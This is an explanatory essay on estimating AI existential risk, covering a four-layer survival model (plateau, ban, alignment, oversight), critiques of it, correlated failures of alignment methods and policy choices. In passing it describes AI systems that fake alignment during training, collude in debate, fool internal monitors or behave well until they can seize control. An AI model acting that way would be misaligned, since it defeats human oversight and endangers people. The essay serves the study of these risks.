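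To estimate the risk, Cappelen and colleagues multiply together the chances that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. The table shows the chance that five imaginary people would each give to a layer *working*.

| Person | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
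| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist thinks each layer is nine times as likely to work as the pessimist does, and so estimates a risk 6,561 times smaller. Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist's numbers unreasonable and put the risk at 5% or more. Even someone who is 80% confident that a plateau will save humanity needs at least 75% confidence in alignment and oversight together to put the risk below 5%.

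These estimates aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's, which stopped at 2070. They cover the next few thousand years, and they count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They leave out a future in which AI systems hold political power but let people run their own lives, even though that could count as permanent disempowerment.

The long period explains much of the pessimism about oversight. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, it would have a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 years. Cappelen and colleagues also think that developers who had a safe system would probably use the extra safety to build something more powerful rather than stop.

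### Critics of the four-layer model

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, objects that the layers depend on each other. The best tools for overseeing powerful AI will probably be other AI systems, which can't be trusted if nobody knows how to align them. Suppose half of the possible ways to make oversight work need aligned AI. If alignment fails, oversight's chance of working drops from 50% to 25%, and the moderate optimist's estimate rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. If instead a third of the ways need aligned AI and another third need a successful ban, the estimate rises to 10.4%.

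This doesn't make the multiplication wrong, because the 50% for oversight was supposed to assume that the other layers had failed. But it shows how easy it is to write down 50% without thinking about what those failures would mean.

Grossi also points out that a failed attempt at a ban could weaken the later layers. If AI research lost its funding and powerful AI arrived anyway, mostly by improving itself, people would have to control it with outdated methods. He thinks something similar happened with nuclear power, where accidents discouraged research that could have produced safer reactors. A ban that continued to fund safety research would avoid part of this problem, although some of that research requires studying powerful models.

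Dung (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, argues that the model overestimates the risk because it can miss ways to survive. For instance, many superhuman AI systems, none of them under human control, could stop each other from taking over. Carlsmith's approach can underestimate the risk because it can miss ways to be destroyed. Dung therefore suggests using survival stories for an upper bound on the risk and destruction stories for a lower bound. Comparing the bounds can also reveal errors. Someone who gave every layer a 50% chance of working and also accepted Soares's 77% would have a lower bound far above their upper bound, so at least one of the estimates would have to be wrong.

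In their replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound, and they are happy to add a future with many AI systems as a fifth story. But they doubt the overestimate is large. They compare their method to listing the obvious reasons why a friend might skip your party, which will probably include the real one.

Grossi thinks unknown survival stories are a bigger problem than that. Adding one layer for "anything else", with a 50% chance of working, halves the risk from 6.25% to 3.1%. If "anything else" is instead counted as four separate stories with a 50% chance each, the risk falls to 0.4%. Nobody has learned anything new about AI, so the result partly depends on how people divide up what they don't know. Soares found the same problem with long lists of premises.

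Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that a technical plateau might not save humanity. AI that never became extremely powerful could still weaken economies and governments until a shock brought them down, as in Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI able to cause extinction slowly would count as extremely powerful, so this wouldn't be a technical plateau. Their reply keeps the model consistent but makes a plateau harder to recognise, because if AI progress stopped tomorrow, nobody could be sure that it had stopped early enough.

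They also answer Svarc's comparison between AI systems and countries. Countries stay at peace partly because each could badly hurt the others, but people may have no comparable way to deter an AI much more powerful than they are.

A world with many AI systems might be safer than a world with one. Suppose a superintelligence has a 60% chance of being aligned. If there is only one, people have a 60% chance of survival. If there are many, about 60% of them will be aligned, and if they all bargain instead of fighting, people might be sure of keeping roughly 60% of the world's resources. Most people would prefer that to a 40% chance of extinction. Cappelen and colleagues warn that the systems might fight, that the misaligned ones might be able to destroy humanity anyway, and that the aligned ones might be weaker because of the alignment tax. The calculation also assumes that whether one system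 is aligned is independent of whether the others are. If every developer used the same flawed method, all the systems could be misaligned.

### Why shared causes matter

As an example with invented numbers, suppose each of the four conditions has a 50% chance of holding and a catastrophe needs all four. If the conditions are independent, there is a 6.25% chance that all four hold (0.5⁴).

Now suppose they share a cause, such as very fast AI progress, which leaves less time for alignment research, makes a lead more valuable and outruns the law. In half of possible worlds progress is fast and each condition has a 90% chance of holding. In the other half it is slow and each has a 10% chance. Each condition still holds 50% of the time overall, but the chance that all four hold is now

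½ × 0.9⁴ + ½ × 0.1⁴ = 32.8%.

The risk is more than five times higher than if the conditions were independent, even though the estimate for each condition is the same. If three of them hold, the fourth has a 90% chance of holding too, rather than 50%, because you are almost certainly in a fast world.

A shared cause also raises the chance that none of the conditions holds, from 6.25% to 32.8%. If any one condition were enough for a catastrophe, the shared cause would therefore lower the risk from 94% to 67%. Correlation is most worrying for people who think a catastrophe requires many things to go wrong together, because they are relying on at least one of those things going right.

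### Do alignment methods fail together?

Dung and Mai reviewed seven alignment methods and judged which of seven conditions could cause each one to fail.

Three of the methods are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models. One trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, another uses ratings from an AI, and a third has a weaker supervisor train a stronger system. Dung and Mai think the same five conditions could defeat all three:

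- AI becomes much more capable than its supervisors, or improves in sudden jumps.
- The model starts pretending to be aligned early in training.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes the model misbehave much more widely.
- Checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- The model learns to behave well in training but not elsewhere.

Using all three methods together would therefore provide much less protection than it seems to. AI debate and representation engineering complement each other better. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, which could expose a model that was only pretending to be aligned, but the debaters might collude. Representation engineering works on patterns inside the model, so it doesn't have that weakness, but a deceptive model might fool it. The main weakness left after combining the two is that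 good behaviour may not carry over to new situations. That weakness affects six of the seven methods, all except Bengio's Scientist AI, which would probably be less capable than ordinary models for some time.

This exploratory study relies on the researchers' judgement. It identifies conditions in which several methods could fail, but does not estimate how often those conditions would occur. Three methods with the same weaknesses could still be safe if those weaknesses rarely caused failures.

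*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Nogueira and colleagues tested twelve AI models on 224 ordinary programming problems. Programs written by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as independence would have allowed. Other research cited in the paper found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models get more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. A company that uses one AI to check another should expect the checker to miss some of the same things.

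Competition probably makes safety methods more likely to fail together. The methods whose weaknesses differ most tend to cost more, so a company in a race will prefer cheaper methods that share weaknesses. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could develop the expensive methods, since those projects have less to lose by falling behind.

### Removing one condition

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that existing analyses of catastrophic AI risk are hard to use for prioritizing safety measures. Extending the invented example shows part of the reason.

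This example keeps the shared cause and assumes that all four conditions together always lead to catastrophe. It also assumes that haste and governance lag lead to catastrophe one time in ten when at least one of the other two conditions is missing, because people might gradually lose control to AI that does what its owners ask. Haste and lag occur together in 41% of cases. All four conditions hold in 32.8% of cases, which leaves 8.2% where haste and lag occur but at least one other condition is missing. A tenth of that 8.2% adds 0.8 percentage points, for a total risk of 33.6%.

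The middle column of this table shows what happens if people completely remove one condition without affecting the others. In the right-hand column, unaligned capability is always fatal by itself, which is close to MIRI's view.

| Condition removed | Risk if all four are needed, or sometimes just haste and lag | Risk if unaligned capability is also enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33.6% | 50.5% |
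| Unaligned capability | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Open-ended goals | 4.1% | 50.5% |
| Competitive haste | 0% | 50% |
| Governance lag | 0% | 50% |

In the middle column, ending haste or lag is best because each route to catastrophe requires both. In the right-hand column, ending either one achieves almost nothing, and solving alignment is much better. Two people could agree on the probability of every condition and still disagree about what to do, because they have different views on which combinations lead to catastrophe.

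Solving alignment is the safest choice for someone who doesn't know which column is right, since it leaves a 4.1% risk in both. But nobody knows how to solve it completely, and partial progress on it isn't necessarily the safest choice. In the middle column, halving the chance of unaligned capability cuts the risk to 18.9%, while halving the chance of haste cuts it to 16.8%. The difference is small enough that the better target is whichever chance is easier to halve.

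The table also assumes that removing one condition doesn't change the others, which is unlikely. Ending haste would give researchers more time to work on alignment. If this halved the chance of unaligned capability, the risk in the right-hand column would fall to 25% instead of staying at 50%. Soares expected alignment to be too hard to solve in the time available, so even on his view reducing haste could be worthwhile.

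Acting on the shared cause might be better still. If people could make sure progress was slow, the risk would fall to 0.1% in the middle column and 10.1% in the right-hand one, even though each condition would still have a 10% chance of holding. This is the best argument for slowing the whole field down, but it depends on fast progress being the shared cause. If the cause is instead that institutions are bad at handling hard problems, extra time will help less.

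### Could preventing accidents delay a ban?

Cappelen and colleagues argue that safety work can make a later catastrophe more likely. In their example, an AI in 2030 could destroy a small city, but a safety system stops it. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research. Ten years later, a more powerful AI gets past the safety system and destroys humanity. They want people to prepare to use an accident, or a near miss, to win support for a ban, but they don't conclude that people should cause accidents or that preventing any particular accident is a mistake. They also see a reason to prefer liability after an accident to licences that prevent one.

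Suppose, again with invented numbers, that preventing an accident makes a ban 1 percentage point less likely, and that a ban would cut the chance of extinction by 10 points. Preventing the accident then adds 0.1 points to the chance of extinction, which for 8 billion people is an average of 8 million deaths. But if the same safety work also teaches researchers something that lowers the chance of extinction by 0.2 points, it both prevents the accident and makes extinction less likely overall. Whether the work raises or lowers the chance of extinction depends on which of these two small effects is larger, and nobody can measure either.

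Sterri and Skjelbred also argue in *Automation and Its Discontents* that companies can describe an accident as a technical fault they have fixed, and that an AI that behaves well until it can win might give no warning. They doubt that it is permissible to accept a higher chance of serious harm to build support for a ban that might never come. Vredenburgh adds that a regulator who left safety rules weak in the hope of a useful accident would be treating the victims merely as a means to help other people.

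Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use anger about job losses to build a campaign for a ban. They think sudden losses would unite workers better than gradual ones, so people who want a ban might even have to support faster automation for a while. This strategy has serious side effects. Mass unemployment could strengthen authoritarian movements or make more skilled people willing to misuse AI, and a worker-led ban might also stop alignment research.

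Cappelen and colleagues doubt that speeding up automation would lead to a ban. Most protests against automation, including the Luddites', have only delayed it, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. Unrest in Europe wouldn't change policy in China, and the more an economy depends on AI, the harder AI is to give up. Speeding up automation therefore looks like a bad gamble, because it would certainly cause harm and might not lead to a ban.

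The size of a disaster doesn't guarantee a ban either. The Hindenburg fire helped end passenger airships, but cars kill more than a million people a year and remain legal. Cappelen and colleagues expect an accident to lead to a ban only if AI clearly caused it and no simple fix would have prevented it.

The incidents of 2026 suggest a better approach, which is to publish near misses. This can create some of the same pressure as an accident without the victims, so developers can prevent accidents and still give the public a reason to act. The Hugging Face attack was far from a mass disaster and didn't lead to a ban, but it helped convince Amodei that safety work needed more time. The approach works only if companies have to report near misses, because a danger that a company stops quietly won't change anyone's mind.

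### Choosing where to act

The invented numbers leave out practical differences between the conditions, such as who can act on them and how long it would take.

| Condition | Who can act | How soon | Main cost | Possible side effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaligned capability | Developers and researchers | Better training and tests now; no date for a full solution | Research time and some lost performance | More obedient AI is also more useful to a dictator |
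| Open-ended goals | Developers and companies that use agents | Weeks or months for many limits | Slower work and more human approval | Customers may move to less careful rivals |
| Competitive haste | Leading companies, the United States and China | Short delays now; a binding agreement could take years | Delayed benefits, such as new medicines | Power may become concentrated, or a secret project may take the lead |
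| Governance lag | Governments | Months for better incident reporting; often years for major laws | Public money and the burden on companies | Early rules may target the wrong danger |

How quickly a remedy takes effect matters a lot if very capable AI is close. A law that would halve the risk but takes five years does nothing to prevent a catastrophe in the third year. Limits on what AI agents can do have the opposite problem, because a company can introduce them quickly but may drop them when a rival starts winning its customers.

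One country can improve its own inspections and incident reporting without waiting for anyone else. But Cappelen and colleagues think a European ban on advanced AI would do little to reduce the total danger if the United States and China kept developing it.

Accumulative risks also need different measures, because they may never produce one shocking accident. Vredenburgh compares them to the risks that built up before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks gradually reduced their cash reserves. While banks could still borrow from each other, nothing went wrong badly enough to prompt stricter rules. Central banks now run stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a sudden shock. Governments could similarly test whether hospitals, payment systems and power grids would keep working if a widely used AI model failed or had to be switched off.

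Accumulative risk is also hard to manage because each decision to build a slightly better AI adds very little danger, so a government that judges decisions one at a time may never find a reason to stop. Cappelen and colleagues reply that this year's development also makes next year's more likely, as people come to depend on the technology, and that a careful government should count this. One way to do so is to set a limit on total risk before companies and voters have more to lose by respecting it.

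Work on one condition can also make another easier to address. Companies lose less by limiting their agents when a binding safety standard is in place, and alignment research makes it easier to agree to that standard. If better methods cut the performance lost to safety from 20% to 2%, companies and governments give up much less by agreeing.
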